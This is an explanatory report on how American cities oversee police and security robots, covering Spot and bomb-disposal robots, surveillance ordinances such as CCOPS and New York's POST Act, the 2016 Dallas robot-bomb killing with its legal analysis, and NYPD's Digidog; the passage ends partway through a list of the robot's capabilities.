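# How cities control police and security robots, and what this shows about AI oversight

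## Police robots and the powers a city has over them

A police robot is a mobile machine that officers send into places they cannot or would rather not enter. Most of those in American police departments are remotely operated robots, which a person directs from a distance while watching live video from an onboard camera. Some also have autonomous functions, such as following a route or avoiding obstacles, which they perform without moment-to-moment human direction. Since 2016, when police in Dallas used a robot to kill a gunman, American cities have argued over which robots their police may have, who must agree first, and whether an officer may ever use one to kill.

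*Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a legal survey, covers machines from aerial drones to underwater robots and sorts their uses into first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. Disputes in city governments have involved only a few types of robot.

### What a person steers and what the machine does

Bomb-disposal robots came first. In 1972 a British army officer, Peter Miller, built one from the chassis of an electric wheelbarrow. It carried a hook under a suspect car so that soldiers could tow the car away without approaching it, according to *The Very First Bomb Disposal Robot*. American police bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s, and many more departments adopted them in the early 2000s, according to Kelly's (2025) Bloomberg article, *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*. A typical model has tracks or wheels, cameras and a gripping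 arm, and a person drives it and operates the arm. Engineers have tried to automate some of this work. *Sandia software makes bomb ’bots smarter*, from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a police robot whose software controls much of how it moves while the operator decides what to do next.

Local police get many of these robots for little or no money through the federal 1033 Program, which passes on surplus military equipment. According to LAist's tally of Southern California agencies, the Los Angeles County Sheriff had received 22 robots worth about $905,000, while Covina, a city of about 50,000 people, had received 18 worth almost $1.7 million.

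Throwable robots weigh a few pounds at most. An officer tosses one through a door or window, then steers it from a handheld controller to see who is inside. The San Francisco Police Department's inventory includes two, the FirstLook and the Recon Scout ThrowBot, along with several larger bomb robots. Trained officers control all of the city's robots remotely, according to the department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots*.

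The police robot that draws crowds and protests is the four-legged Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics. It weighs 75 pounds, climbs stairs and opens doors. It starts at around $100,000, though the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including add-ons. By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (heavily armed units that handle sieges) in the United States and Canada had it, according to the company's own count, published by Kelly. The operator uses a tablet to choose where Spot goes, and the robot uses onboard sensors to map its surroundings and work out how to walk there. If it falls, the operator taps a button and it rights itself, as Boston Dynamics' *Spot to the Rescue* explains. Spot can also learn a route and walk it without an operator, which is useful for inspecting pipes in a factory.

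This mix of remote control and autonomy makes rules hard to write. The Oakland Police Department's *DGO I 26*, a standing order on robots, defines a robot as a machine "guided and remotely controlled by a human individual", and a footnote excludes any that are autonomous or partially autonomous. Read literally, the order might not cover a Spot finding its own way around a chair.

Drones can do more on their own. A pilot decides where the aircraft goes and where the camera points, but the aircraft keeps itself level and holds its position against the wind. Many models can also fly to a point on a map and return by themselves. Some departments now send a drone to an emergency call, often before officers arrive, a practice called drone as first responder. Legged robots have the advantage indoors. Ryan Calo, a robotics law professor at the University of Washington, told Kelly that few drones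 can reliably run autonomous missions there. A Massachusetts trooper who operates Spot also gets about an hour and a half from its battery, compared with 20 to 30 minutes from a drone's.

Wheeled patrol robots move more autonomously than other police robots, but their tasks are the most limited. The best known is the K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope, an egg-shaped machine of about 400 pounds that rolls around a mapped area, avoids people and streams video. It has no arms or weapons. A person watches the video and decides whether anything needs a response, although software is changing that job. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes software, developed with six police agencies, that uses a language model to pick out events in patrol footage so that one operator can supervise several robots.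 The professionals who tried it reported less manual work but worried about false alarms and privacy.

None of these machines, as American police use them, relies on software to choose whom to hurt. Whenever police have used a robot to deliver force, a person gave the order and worked the controls.

### Who decides what the police may own

The United States has no national police force for ordinary crime, and each city runs its own department. In most large cities the mayor appoints the chief; elsewhere an appointed city manager does. The council passes the budget and the local laws, called ordinances. The chief writes the department's internal rules and, unless someone objects, picks the equipment. A few cities, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, put a civilian police commission between the chief and the politicians. State legislatures can overrule all of these local authorities.

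Courts have limited control over police equipment. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and judges generally apply it after the fact to one search or one use of force, not to the purchase of a robot. Watching a public place usually isn't a search either, and in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) the Supreme Court held that police needed no warrant to look down into a fenced backyard from an aeroplane at 1,000 feet. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) the Court required a warrant for scanning a home with a thermal imager. When judges review a use of force, they apply the test from *Graham v. Connor* (1989) and consider what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done. That test leaves open what force an officer may use when operating a robot from a screen two streets away.

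These rulings limit how police use a machine once they have it. Cities decide through local politics whether police should have it at all, and they can do this in several ways.

- Budget and contract: the council can refuse the money, and whoever signed a contract can end it. A former police chief gave cities the same advice about licence plate readers, to start by following the money, in Lawrence (2026), in *Cities have power over surveillance technology*.
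- Approval rule: police may not acquire or use a technology until an elected body votes for it. California's AB 481 imposes such a rule across the state for police military equipment, a category that includes City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481* page's "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles.
- Disclosure rule: police must publish what they use and how, but need nobody's consent. New York City's POST Act of 2020 is the main example.
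- Advisory commission: appointed residents study a proposal in public and make a recommendation, which the council is free to ignore.
- Inspector general: an official outside the police chain of command audits the department and publishes the findings, usually without power to order a change.
- Public records request: anyone can demand documents under state law, though police can often withhold material about investigations.
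- Lawsuit: a resident or an organisation asks a judge to enforce a rule. This needs a rule to enforce, and a plaintiff whom the law allows to sue.
- Ballot measure: where the city charter permits, voters adopt or repeal a rule directly. They can loosen controls this way as well as tighten them.

### The model surveillance ordinance

Many of the approval rules are based on one template from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU of Northern California (2014) published a regional version in November 2014, and the national campaign, Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), began on 21 September 2016. According to ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance*, police departments in most cities chose spying technologies without the knowledge of the public or its elected officials. The campaign proposed that cities pass surveillance ordinances, which are city laws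 that set conditions on how city departments acquire and use surveillance technology.

The current text, the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), requires a department to get council approval before it applies for a grant, accepts a donation, borrows a device or uses an old one for a new purpose. The list is deliberately broad, because a rule that applied only to purchases would not cover Covina's 18 robots. The department must first publish an impact report that covers the cost, the places where it will use the technology and the possible harm to civil liberties. It must also publish a use policy that lists permitted and forbidden uses and limits how long data can be kept. Both documents must be public for at least 21 days before a hearing. The council may approve only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the technology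 will not burden one group more than another.

Departments have 120 days to begin seeking approval for equipment already in service, and must stop using it if the council has not agreed within 180 days of receiving the request. Every year the police report on uses, complaints, violations and costs, and the council decides again whether to approve the equipment. Anyone can sue over a breach and recover legal fees if they win, and a knowing violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $2,500. Police may depart from the approved policies only during a declared state of emergency. Cities have often written a broader exception that lets police use unapproved technology in urgent circumstances and report it later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that a loosely written exception will defeat the approval requirement.

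The model ordinance's list of examples runs from licence plate readers to light bulbs with hidden sensors but doesn't mention robots or drones. They are covered by a general clause on any device or vehicle that carries surveillance equipment. A police robot is therefore subject to the ordinance because it has a camera, regardless of the physical harm it could do to a person. The ACLU (2017) tried to close that gap with a variant that extended the council's vote to military equipment.

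Autonomy gets even less attention. A device needs new approval only if its capabilities differ "in any significant way" from a version the council has already accepted. A software update that lets a robot patrol by itself would presumably count as significant, but somebody in the department has to notice it and say so. Seattle's experience gives some reason to doubt that this would happen. The city passed one of the first and strongest surveillance ordinances in 2017. Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019) report in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* that the staff who carried out the ordinance did not regard any of their tools as algorithmic, even those that used machine learning to read plates or recognise faces. They were thinking about data collection and privacy, the subjects the ordinance emphasised.

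By March 2026, 26 jurisdictions had adopted a version, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance*. The ACLU of Georgia gave the same figure that August and put the population covered at nearly 18 million. These figures overstate the reach of the approval rule because they include New York, whose law gives the council no vote and whose 8.8 million residents are about half of the total. Almost all the other versions require an elected body's approval, but only several have enforcement mechanisms, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The Policing Project at New York University's law school thought the original was demanding enough to put cities off, so it drafted the *Authorized Policing Technology (APT) Act* as a streamlined alternative.

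Cities are still passing new laws. Urbana, Illinois, voted in August 2026 to require council approval of new police technology (WAND-TV, *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*). In November, Anchorage adopted reporting and oversight requirements for drones, AI programs and license plate readers (Hughes, *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance*, 2026). But after ten years of campaigning, only a small fraction of American cities have such laws.

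### The case for police robots and the case against

Police argue that robots keep officers safer, because a robot can look at a suspicious package or an armed man while officers stay behind cover. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, in 2024, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Police sent in Spot to corner him, followed with tear gas and arrested him. The robot's operator told Kelly that the suspect was stunned. Federal officials make the same argument. When the Department of Homeland Security tested a Spot-based robot with first responders in El Paso, the department's programme manager said that going forward "creates unnecessary risk" for bomb technicians, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026).

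Zhou and colleagues cite national data showing that public safety workers are injured at more than four times the average rate, and a Justice Department study that found nearly 1,300 injuries in one year at 18 local agencies. But those figures cover the whole job, and a robot can remove only part of the risk. Pusic and Garon (2024) point out in *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing* that bomb scares and hostage takings are "extremely rare", and they consider the price of a robot dog reason enough for most cities to go without one.

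Critics have three larger worries, and the first is surveillance. A robot can carry a camera into places that a fixed camera cannot see. Beryl Lipton of the EFF told Kelly that calling the machine a dog makes the public fond of "another piece of police technology".

The second is force. According to an essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams (2022), tools that let an operator use force remotely and without risk make it "inevitable that force will be overused", and the signal may fail or a hacker may take over the robot. "Inevitable" is too strong. An officer controlling a robot from a tablet is not in danger, so he loses one of the usual grounds for shooting and has more time to wait, as the police did in Hyannis. But he also loses the fear that might have kept him from going in at all. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the rules let him attach to the robot.

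The last concern is where police will use the robots. The ACLU argues that police surveillance already affects poor neighbourhoods and communities of colour most, and it expects new tools to follow the same pattern. Its prediction for robots is an inference from cameras and plate readers, because there are too few ground robots to have much of a record. The model ordinance would create that record by requiring an annual report that breaks down deployments by census tract.

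Few people on either side want officers to walk up to bombs. They disagree mostly about who should set the rules for using robots. Boston Dynamics requires police customers to explain how they will use Spot before it ships one. Lipton does not think the public can rely on a company's goodwill, and wants state and ideally federal law, with city councils involved. Calo fears that too many robots would "further dehumanize police" but supports their use in situations that a department has "specified in writing in advance", which Dallas had not done by July 2016.

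## Dallas, 2016: a robot used to kill with no rule in place

On the evening of 7 July 2016, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest against the police killings of Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota earlier that week. Shortly before 9 p.m., Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist who had served in Afghanistan, parked near the march and began shooting at the police. He killed five officers, four from the city force and one from the transit police, and wounded nine other officers and two civilians.

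Johnson was bleeding when he shot his way into El Centro College. Officers followed the blood and cornered him on the second floor, at the end of a hallway about 30 feet long. Larry Gordon, a SWAT negotiator, talked to him for four hours from that distance, according to Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*. Johnson laughed, sang, asked how many officers he had killed and claimed to have planted bombs around the city. Searches later found none. The police chief, David Brown, thought Johnson was delusional, but Gordon found him lucid.

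His bullets went through the drywall, so the negotiators had no safe cover, and police feared he would charge them. Officers later said they had considered firing a .50-calibre rifle at him, as they had a year earlier at a gunman's armoured van, but the walls were thin and students might have been behind them. They also considered abseiling down the building or blasting through the ceiling, but judged both too dangerous for the officers involved.

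Brown asked his team for another idea, Lauren Silverman reported for the public radio station KERA. Their plan was to put explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. "They improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes," Brown told CNN, in an interview quoted in MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*. The Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas, ‘Killer Robots’* (2023) describes body camera footage of officers wondering whether they needed a spare in case the robot "goes down again". The Texas radio station KFYO reported that Brown said afterwards he had made the decision himself because negotiations had failed.

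The police drove the robot up to a wall with Johnson on the other side and set off the charge at about 2.30 a.m., killing him. No American police force had deliberately killed anyone with a robot before. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies police technology, points out in *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks* that a person controlled the robot throughout.

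The charge was C4 plastic explosive with detonating cord and weighed about a pound, according to a police statement in 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016). In the same statement, police identified the robot as a Remotec F-5, but they corrected this to an Andros Mark V-A1 two days later, according to Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect*. MuckRock, a site that publishes public records, traced the robot to the federal surplus programme, while True Crime News' *How police used robot, explosives to take out Dallas sniper* reports that the department bought it in 2008 for $151,000. Either way, the city acquired it to deal with bombs. MuckRock obtained 12 pages of the department's training material and found no sign that anyone had previously considered arming the robot.

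### What followed the killing

Brown had no regrets. "And I'll do it again if presented with the same circumstances," he told CNN three days after the attack.

Prosecutors took the case to a grand jury, as they must with every police shooting, and the grand jury declined to bring charges in January 2018, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. A grand jury meets in private and decides whether the evidence supports a criminal charge. It does not decide whether a police chief should have the option of a robot bomb or who should have to agree to its use. It is unclear whether the department reviewed the tactic internally.

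The public could not easily form its own view either. After the grand jury's decision, the Austin radio station KUT reported that officials had withheld the ballistics reports and the transcripts of the negotiation. That October, the Dallas television station WFAA requested the whole investigation file. City and police officials repeatedly tried to withhold it, and for more than a year after the state attorney general ruled for the station, they released only small parts of it. Most of the photographs and video came out in 2021, after WFAA complained to the attorney general again, so residents waited five years to see much of the evidence on which Brown's defence rested.

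On the available evidence, neither Dallas nor Texas wrote a rule in response to the killing, though the police department may have issued an order that went unreported. In July 2023 a police spokeswoman told the Dallas Observer that Texas law allowed the department to use a robot bomb again. She described the robots' role as talking to suspects and entering unsafe areas, and the newspaper reported no new rule on arming them. *Regulating Police Robots* lists seven states that have addressed weapons on police drones, and Texas is not among them. Federal aviation rules now forbid armed drones altogether, but they don't apply to robots on the ground.

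### The deadly force test when the officer is somewhere else

Most of the constitutional law on when American police may kill comes from two Supreme Court decisions. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot a burglary suspect in the back of the head as he climbed a fence, though the officer was fairly sure the suspect was unarmed. The Court held that killing a suspect is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, and so must be reasonable. Police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe the suspect threatens serious physical harm to the officer or to others. They must also give a warning where feasible.

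*Graham v. Connor*, the source of the "reasonable officer on the scene" standard, extended the reasonableness test to every claim of excessive force during an arrest or stop. In that case, police had injured a diabetic man they mistook for a drunk. FLETC's *Part II*, a text from the federal police training centres, lists the main factors as the severity of the crime, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. According to the opinion on FindLaw, hindsight and the officer's motives don't count.

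Johnson's case is easy on severity and resistance, because he had murdered five people and was still armed. The immediate threat is harder to establish, because whoever drove the robot and pressed the detonator did not have to stand in front of his gun. But danger to "others" counts under *Garner*, so the operator can rely on the danger to the officers in the hallway. Danger to the robot would not be enough, because shooting at a machine is property damage, which would not by itself justify killing him.

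Students may have been in danger too. NBC Philadelphia reported that 58 were trapped in the college during the attack. Officers had been taking people out by another staircase, and it is unclear how many were left at 2.30 a.m. The legal argument depends partly on that number. If everyone else had left, the police around the corner were at greatest risk and could in principle have moved back and waited. But if people were still inside, moving back might have let Johnson reach them. His false claim about the bombs also supports the police's case, because the legal test is what an officer could reasonably have believed at the time.

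Using a robot from a distance can also give police more options. Courts generally require police to choose a reasonable option, not the least harmful one, but a reasonable officer ought to consider what the robot makes possible. Later in 2016, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to take a gun away from a barricaded man, and police abroad have fitted robots with pepper spray and tear gas. Gas or a robot arm might not have worked on Johnson, who had a rifle and a clear view down a hallway. Still, the claim that there was "no other option", as Fortune (2016) reported Brown's explanation, needs more support when the officer making the choice is out of range.

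An officer using a robot also has more time. *Graham* gives police leeway because they often have to make split-second judgments. Brown's team took up to 20 minutes to make a plan, and then someone had to load the robot and drive it down the hall. In 2016 that might have made little difference in a Texas federal court, because the appeals court for the region looked only at whether an officer was in danger at the moment he used deadly force. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), and judges must now consider the whole encounter. In the Dallas case, the ambush and the four hours of talks would support the police, but the planning would weaken any claim that they had to act quickly. The Court did not decide how to treat danger that an officer helped to create, for example by holding a position 30 feet from a gunman.

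Under *Garner* and *Graham*, courts judge whether the force was reasonable, regardless of whether anyone approved the weapon beforehand, so an officer fighting for his life may use whatever is at hand. Still, written rules can influence what counts as reasonable. In *Garner*, the justices looked at police policies around the country and found that 86.8% explicitly forbade shooting at just any fleeing felon. They took this as evidence that a stricter rule would not cripple the police. A judge in 2016 would have found hardly any policies on robot bombs to consult.

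It is unclear whether police need a legislature's permission to arm a robot, because courts have disagreed about how far a general power to keep the peace extends. Max Isaacs, Barry Friedman and Farhang Heydari suggest in *Regulating Police Robots* that judges may come to decide that this power covers bomb disposal but that robots equipped to use force need specific approval. The ACLU's model ordinance, which requires a council vote before police use existing surveillance equipment for a new purpose, came out two months after the killing. Even with such a law, no council could have met, debated and voted in the 20 minutes Brown's team took, so only a rule written earlier could have governed his decision.

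Police who improvise with explosives can do more damage than they intend, as happened in Dixmont, Maine, in June 2018. During a standoff, state police used a robot to place a charge at Michael Grendell's house. They wanted to knock down one wall so that they could see him, but the entire house collapsed, according to the Bangor Daily News (2019). Grendell walked out, and police shot him. He survived and sued, alleging among other things that they had used too much explosive. The state settled for $400,000, the most that Maine law allows in such a case, the Bangor Daily News (2022) reported. Because a settlement creates no precedent, the next police force to use a robot this way will have little more law to guide it than Dallas had.

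That gap also makes it harder for victims to win lawsuits. Under a doctrine called qualified immunity, officers are not personally liable for damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which in practice often means that an earlier court ruled on nearly identical facts. One court had held that police may not set a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but a later court decided that this ruling did not clearly protect a man sitting with his hands up. If courts require that close a match, the first person hurt by a new kind of robot has a poor chance of winning damages from the officers.

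### The argument over killing at a distance

Elizabeth Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) mostly concerns future machines that might decide for themselves when to use force, which the Dallas robot could not do. But her main legal point also applies to robots with remote operators. Courts have given police wide latitude to use force because they picture an officer who fears for his life, and it is hard to see why someone in no danger should get the same latitude. Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police’s ‘Bomb Robot’ Raises Sticky Questions* quotes her asking what "objectively reasonable" robotic force would look like when the police are far from the suspect.

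*Garner* gives her some support. The Court noted that the old rule, which let police kill any fleeing felon, dated from a time when deadly force usually meant a hand-to-hand struggle that also put the officer at risk. Handguns let officers kill from a distance, so the same rule had harsher consequences. The justices were not thinking of robots, and this was one of several reasons they gave for rejecting the rule, but they did accept that a change in weapons can make an old rule too permissive.

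Joh also worried that the exception would spread. "Extreme emergencies shouldn't define the scope of more ordinary situations," she told the Associated Press. She doubted that a ban covering only lethal robots would hold. Allowing robots with Tasers as a compromise could still lead to deaths, since at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where police used Tasers. She also thought police would resist any ban once criminals had armed robots of their own.

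Joh wanted national rules because she had watched police departments buy body cameras first and work out policies later. The federal government can't order local police to adopt a policy, but it can attach conditions to its funding. Joh proposed requiring departments that receive federal funds for robots to write guidelines before arming them. This is a sensible use of the government's power over grants, but it would do less about robots that departments already own. Explosives for those robots are cheap, with an expert quoted by True Crime News putting a pound of C4 at about $20 in bulk.

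The police reply to Joh is that there were frightened officers at the scene in Dallas, even if they weren't the ones operating the robot. Brown had decided that any attempt to arrest or shoot Johnson would put officers in too much danger, according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016). In Jacobo's *Robot Bomb Used to Kill Dallas Suspect Appears to Be First Time* (2016), David Klinger, a criminologist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, said that using the robot made "perfect sense". Joe Pappalardo, who then edited the Dallas Observer, thought it hard to argue that nobody was in immediate danger, since the bomb threat meant that anyone who approached Johnson might have been blown up.

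This is a strong answer on the facts of Dallas. Police snipers already kill from positions of safety to protect other people, and the law doesn't require them to walk into the line of fire first. But the answer works only when other people are in danger, so it would not cover a man alone in a house with the street cleared. A department that accepts it could put that limit in writing.

Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari are less sure that distance makes police more careful. A robot may get close enough to use a Taser where an officer on foot would have needed a gun. But a person on a screen is easier to treat as a target, and one military drone pilot compared his job to a video game. When several people share a decision, each may feel less responsible for it, though a group might also be calmer than one officer alone. The evidence comes largely from military drones, and *Regulating Police Robots*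 calls for more study.

The three lean towards never arming police robots. For cities that do, they want strict requirements to de-escalate first, a supervisor's approval before the weapon will work, and an independent public review after every use. They also suggest allowing robotic force only where it is less lethal than the force it replaces. Dallas can claim to have met the first two conditions, since police negotiated for hours and the chief gave the order himself. But there was no such public review, and the pound of C4 police used was no less lethal than a rifle.

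Few police departments have wanted to follow Dallas in using a robot to kill. The Dallas Observer concluded in 2023 that fears of a wave of killer robots had largely not come true. It gave cost as one reason, since bomb robots in two neighbouring cities cost between $160,000 and $280,000. The rarity of such standoffs is probably a better explanation than cost, because the Dallas robot survived its own bomb with a damaged arm. Police have still asked for the power to use lethal robots in advance. San Francisco's police did so in 2022, and the city's supervisors approved the request, then reversed their decision within days.

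## New York's robot dog, 2020 to 2026

Unlike Dallas, whose police had no rule to consult when they armed their robot, New York had a law on surveillance technology before its police got a robot dog. On 15 July 2020, Mayor Bill de Blasio signed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, or POST Act, which requires the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to publish what surveillance technology it uses and the rules for using it. On 23 September, the department leased a Spot robot dog from Boston Dynamics, which officers nicknamed Digidog. The NYPD did not publish a separate policy for robots of this kind until 4 February 2026, more than five years later.

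Between 2020 and 2026, New York's police gave back their robot dog and bought two that were more capable. They also argued with the city's auditors over whether they could treat a walking robot as a type of camera.

### The lease and the backlash of 2021

Auditors read the lease and other police records for the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024). The lease covered Spot's Explorer model, which Boston Dynamics advertised as its most basic package. The rent was $7,850 a month for 12 months, or $94,200 in all, according to Annese's *NYPD returns ‘scary’ robot dog to manufacturer after backlash*. The auditors, who had the manufacturer's manual and the police operating guide, describe an officer piloting the robot with joysticks on a tablet. Criminal Legal News' *NYPD Forced to Put Down “Digidog” Robot*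 wrongly says that artificial intelligence steered it in place of a remote operator.

Police took Digidog to crime scenes in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, according to Snopes' *Does the NYPD Use Robot Dogs in Its Police Work?*. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez criticised the police on Twitter after they brought it to a home invasion on 23 February 2021. On 12 April, a Twitter user posted a video of the robot. Police had brought it to a public housing building while responding to a domestic dispute that might have involved a gun, according to Gizmodo's *NYPD was forced to abandon ‘digidog’*. Police said the robot played no active part in the call. Some critics saw it as a sign of how aggressively police treat poor communities, while others objected to the cost or feared for civil liberties.

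The police department has given two different figures for how often it used this first robot. In 2021 its deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism, John Miller, counted six field uses in a little under a year. The department later told the auditors there had been three, all in 2021. Perhaps Miller included calls where officers brought the robot but left it in the van, but nobody has published a list that would settle it.

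De Blasio suggested that the city "rethink" the robot. Days later, council speaker Corey Johnson and Manhattan councilman Ben Kallos subpoenaed the police department's agreements with Boston Dynamics (Meyer, *City council subpoenas NYPD for cost of robot dog*). The police replied that they had ended the contract, worth roughly $94,000, on 22 April (Connecticut Public, 2021). They had planned to keep testing the robot until August.

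Miller continued to defend the robot. He said that it kept officers out of danger, that it was cheaper and more advanced than the robots the force already had, and that it had become a "target" in arguments over race and surveillance. Fortune (2021) quoted him complaining that opponents had found the language "to somehow make this evil". De Blasio's spokesperson was glad to see it go, and his office called it creepy and alienating. Kallos wanted the money spent on community policing. In March he had also introduced a bill to ban weaponised police robots, but it would not have stopped the police from using Digidog, which carried no weapon.

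The council had not voted to lease the robot or to send it back. The subpoena revealed the price, and bad publicity was much of the reason the robot was sent back. But police officials and a mayor had made that decision, and the next mayor was free to reverse it.

### How the POST Act works

The POST Act requires the police to disclose their surveillance technology but does not require a council vote on it. The Act covers any equipment or software that can collect, keep, process or share audio, video, location, thermal, biometric or similar information, with exceptions such as office equipment and parking ticket devices.

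Police must post a draft impact and use policy on their website at least 90 days before using a new surveillance technology. Residents have 45 days to send comments to the police commissioner, who must consider them and publish a final policy within another 45 days. The department doesn't have to adopt any of the suggestions (City & State, 2024).

Each policy must cover ten subjects, including what the technology can do, the rules for its use, how long police keep the data, which outsiders can see it, and any tests of the technology's effects on health and safety. The last of the ten was oddly worded in the 2020 law, which required police to address whether the *policy*, rather than the technology, might affect protected groups unequally. Police could therefore comply without discussing which neighbourhoods they sent a robot to.

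The Department of Investigation, the city's anti-corruption agency, audits the policies every year through its inspector general for the police. The police must respond to the inspector general's reports within 90 days, but the recommendations are not binding, as the NYPD notes on the web page where it posts its responses.

When police enhance a technology they already have, or put it to a new use, they only need to publish an addendum to the existing policy. Residents get no advance notice or comment period, so a department in a hurry has a strong reason to describe a new machine as a version of an old one.

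### A robot in a policy on cameras

The law gave the police 180 days to draft policies for the technology they already used. According to Biometric Update, they produced 36, many of which covered several devices, and said that this grouping had helped them meet the deadline. Digidog went into the policy on "situational awareness cameras", which officers use to look inside a dangerous place before they enter. The policy covered four types of camera, including one attached to a remote-controlled robot, and gave Digidog as an example of that type. It described Digidog as able to transmit video and sound and to let officers talk with people nearby. It omitted that Digidog could climb stairs, that it might hurt somebody, and that it belonged to a company rather than the police.

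The final version of the policy is dated 11 April 2021, the day before the video appeared on Twitter. The police have since maintained that they issued the policy before Digidog's first deployment. That might be true of the draft, which the law required by January, but it cannot be true of the final version, because officers took the robot to the home invasion almost seven weeks before 11 April.

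In November 2022 the inspector general published the first annual audit. The auditors found that the police had largely complied with the duty to issue policies, but that much of the text was boilerplate, too vague to inform the public or for the auditors to check. They also objected to single policies that covered a whole family of devices, because these could shield any one device from scrutiny. They wrote that the police reading of the law was "contrary to the intent of the POST Act" (quoted in City & State, 2023).

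The audit made 15 recommendations, the first of which was to write a policy for each technology. The police rejected 14 of them, an unusually high share. As of March 2026, they were rejecting 47 of the 275 recommendations that the inspector general's office had made to them between 2015 and 2025, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026).

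### The return in 2023, with forfeited money

De Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, a former police captain, wanted the robot back. On 11 April 2023 he announced that Digidog was "out of the pound" (Matthews, 2023, *Eric Adams hails arrival of robot police dog called 'creepy'*). StateScoop reported that he blamed the earlier withdrawal on "a few loud people". This time the police had bought two robots outright, for bomb threats, hostage negotiations and other high-risk calls.

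The two robots cost about $750,000, or $375,000 each, 50% more than Massachusetts paid for each of its robots. Miller had said in 2021 that the robot was cheaper than the ones it would replace. At the new price, it cost more than the bomb robots of Dallas's neighbours.

Frank Digiacomo, who commands the unit that operates the robots, said they were paid for with forfeited assets, which are money and property that authorities take in criminal cases (Amsterdam News, 2023). The funds came through the Equitable Sharing Program, which gives local police part of what the federal government collects, according to a National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA) summary of Politico's reporting.

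The source of the money affected who could object. A council can normally refuse to fund equipment it dislikes. But New York keeps forfeiture money in trust accounts outside the budget, and the mayor's budget office can have it transferred for spending without the council's approval, sometimes after a programme has already begun, according to the New York City Independent Budget Office's *City Still Spending Asset Forfeiture Funds From the 2015 BNP Paribas Settlement* (2019). That report mainly covers forfeitures under state law. The federal programme has more detailed spending rules and requires annual disclosure, but the disclosure comes after the money is spent and probably gave the council no more power to refuse. In 2019 forfeitures supplied almost a tenth of the police department's non-staff budget, and the technical unit that looks after Digidog had already used some of the state forfeiture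 money to buy drones.

Police could have followed the POST Act's full procedure without delaying their use of the robots. Their purchase records are dated 18 January 2023. If they had posted a draft policy that day, the 90 days would have ended on 18 April, and the department did not use either robot until July.

On 18 April a parking garage collapsed on Ann Street in Manhattan, and a robot dog with a Dalmatian paint job went into the wreckage. Adams pointed to this as a success, saying that without the robot "we would have placed those firefighters in jeopardy". But the auditors list it as a fire department deployment, and the fire department had been using a Digidog for a year before the police bought theirs. The deployment is good evidence that a walking robot helps in a collapsed building, which hardly anyone had disputed, but it doesn't answer the objections to sending one into people's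 homes. The police used theirs once in 2023, inside a residence, and the auditors knew of no later use by May 2024. A robot for rare emergencies will sit idle most of the time, but the council might have wanted to discuss the purchase first, since each robot cost $375,000.

### The 2024 audit

On the day of Adams's announcement, the police published five addenda to existing policies. These covered a subway patrol robot, a launcher that sticks GPS trackers to fleeing cars, and two phone apps. None covered Digidog, because the police thought its 2021 mention in the cameras policy was enough.

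The Legal Aid Society, which provides lawyers to poor New Yorkers, complained to the inspector general in June. In the society's *Legal Aid Calls on Watchdogs to Investigate Adams Administration’s Rollout* (2023), its attorney Shane Ferro argued that all five technologies were new and that the police had broken the law by skipping both the 90 days' notice and the comment period.

At a council hearing that December, the police answered that one surveillance technology can include many models and types of equipment, and that the law does not require a policy and a comment period "for each type of hardware". This argument is reasonable up to a point, because residents would soon ignore requests for comment if the city issued one for every new model of camera. The auditors accepted part of it, agreeing that a new device needs no new policy if an existing one already describes everything it can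 do. They also conceded that the POST Act gave no guidance on what counts as a separate technology.

Their report, published on 30 May 2024, found that the police had been right to use addenda for the other four technologies, although the addenda left out required information. They sided with Legal Aid on Digidog, which they regarded as a robot that carries cameras, with abilities well beyond those in the cameras policy. They thought it should have had its own policy before police used it in 2021. They also compared the purchase records with the policy and found that the 2023 robots could do several things the police had never disclosed in connection with Digidog.

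- Arm: each robot has an arm about 3.25 feet long that can lift about 24 pounds, drag 55 and open doors. It has a camera in its gripper, so an officer can look behind or inside things that the robot has moved.
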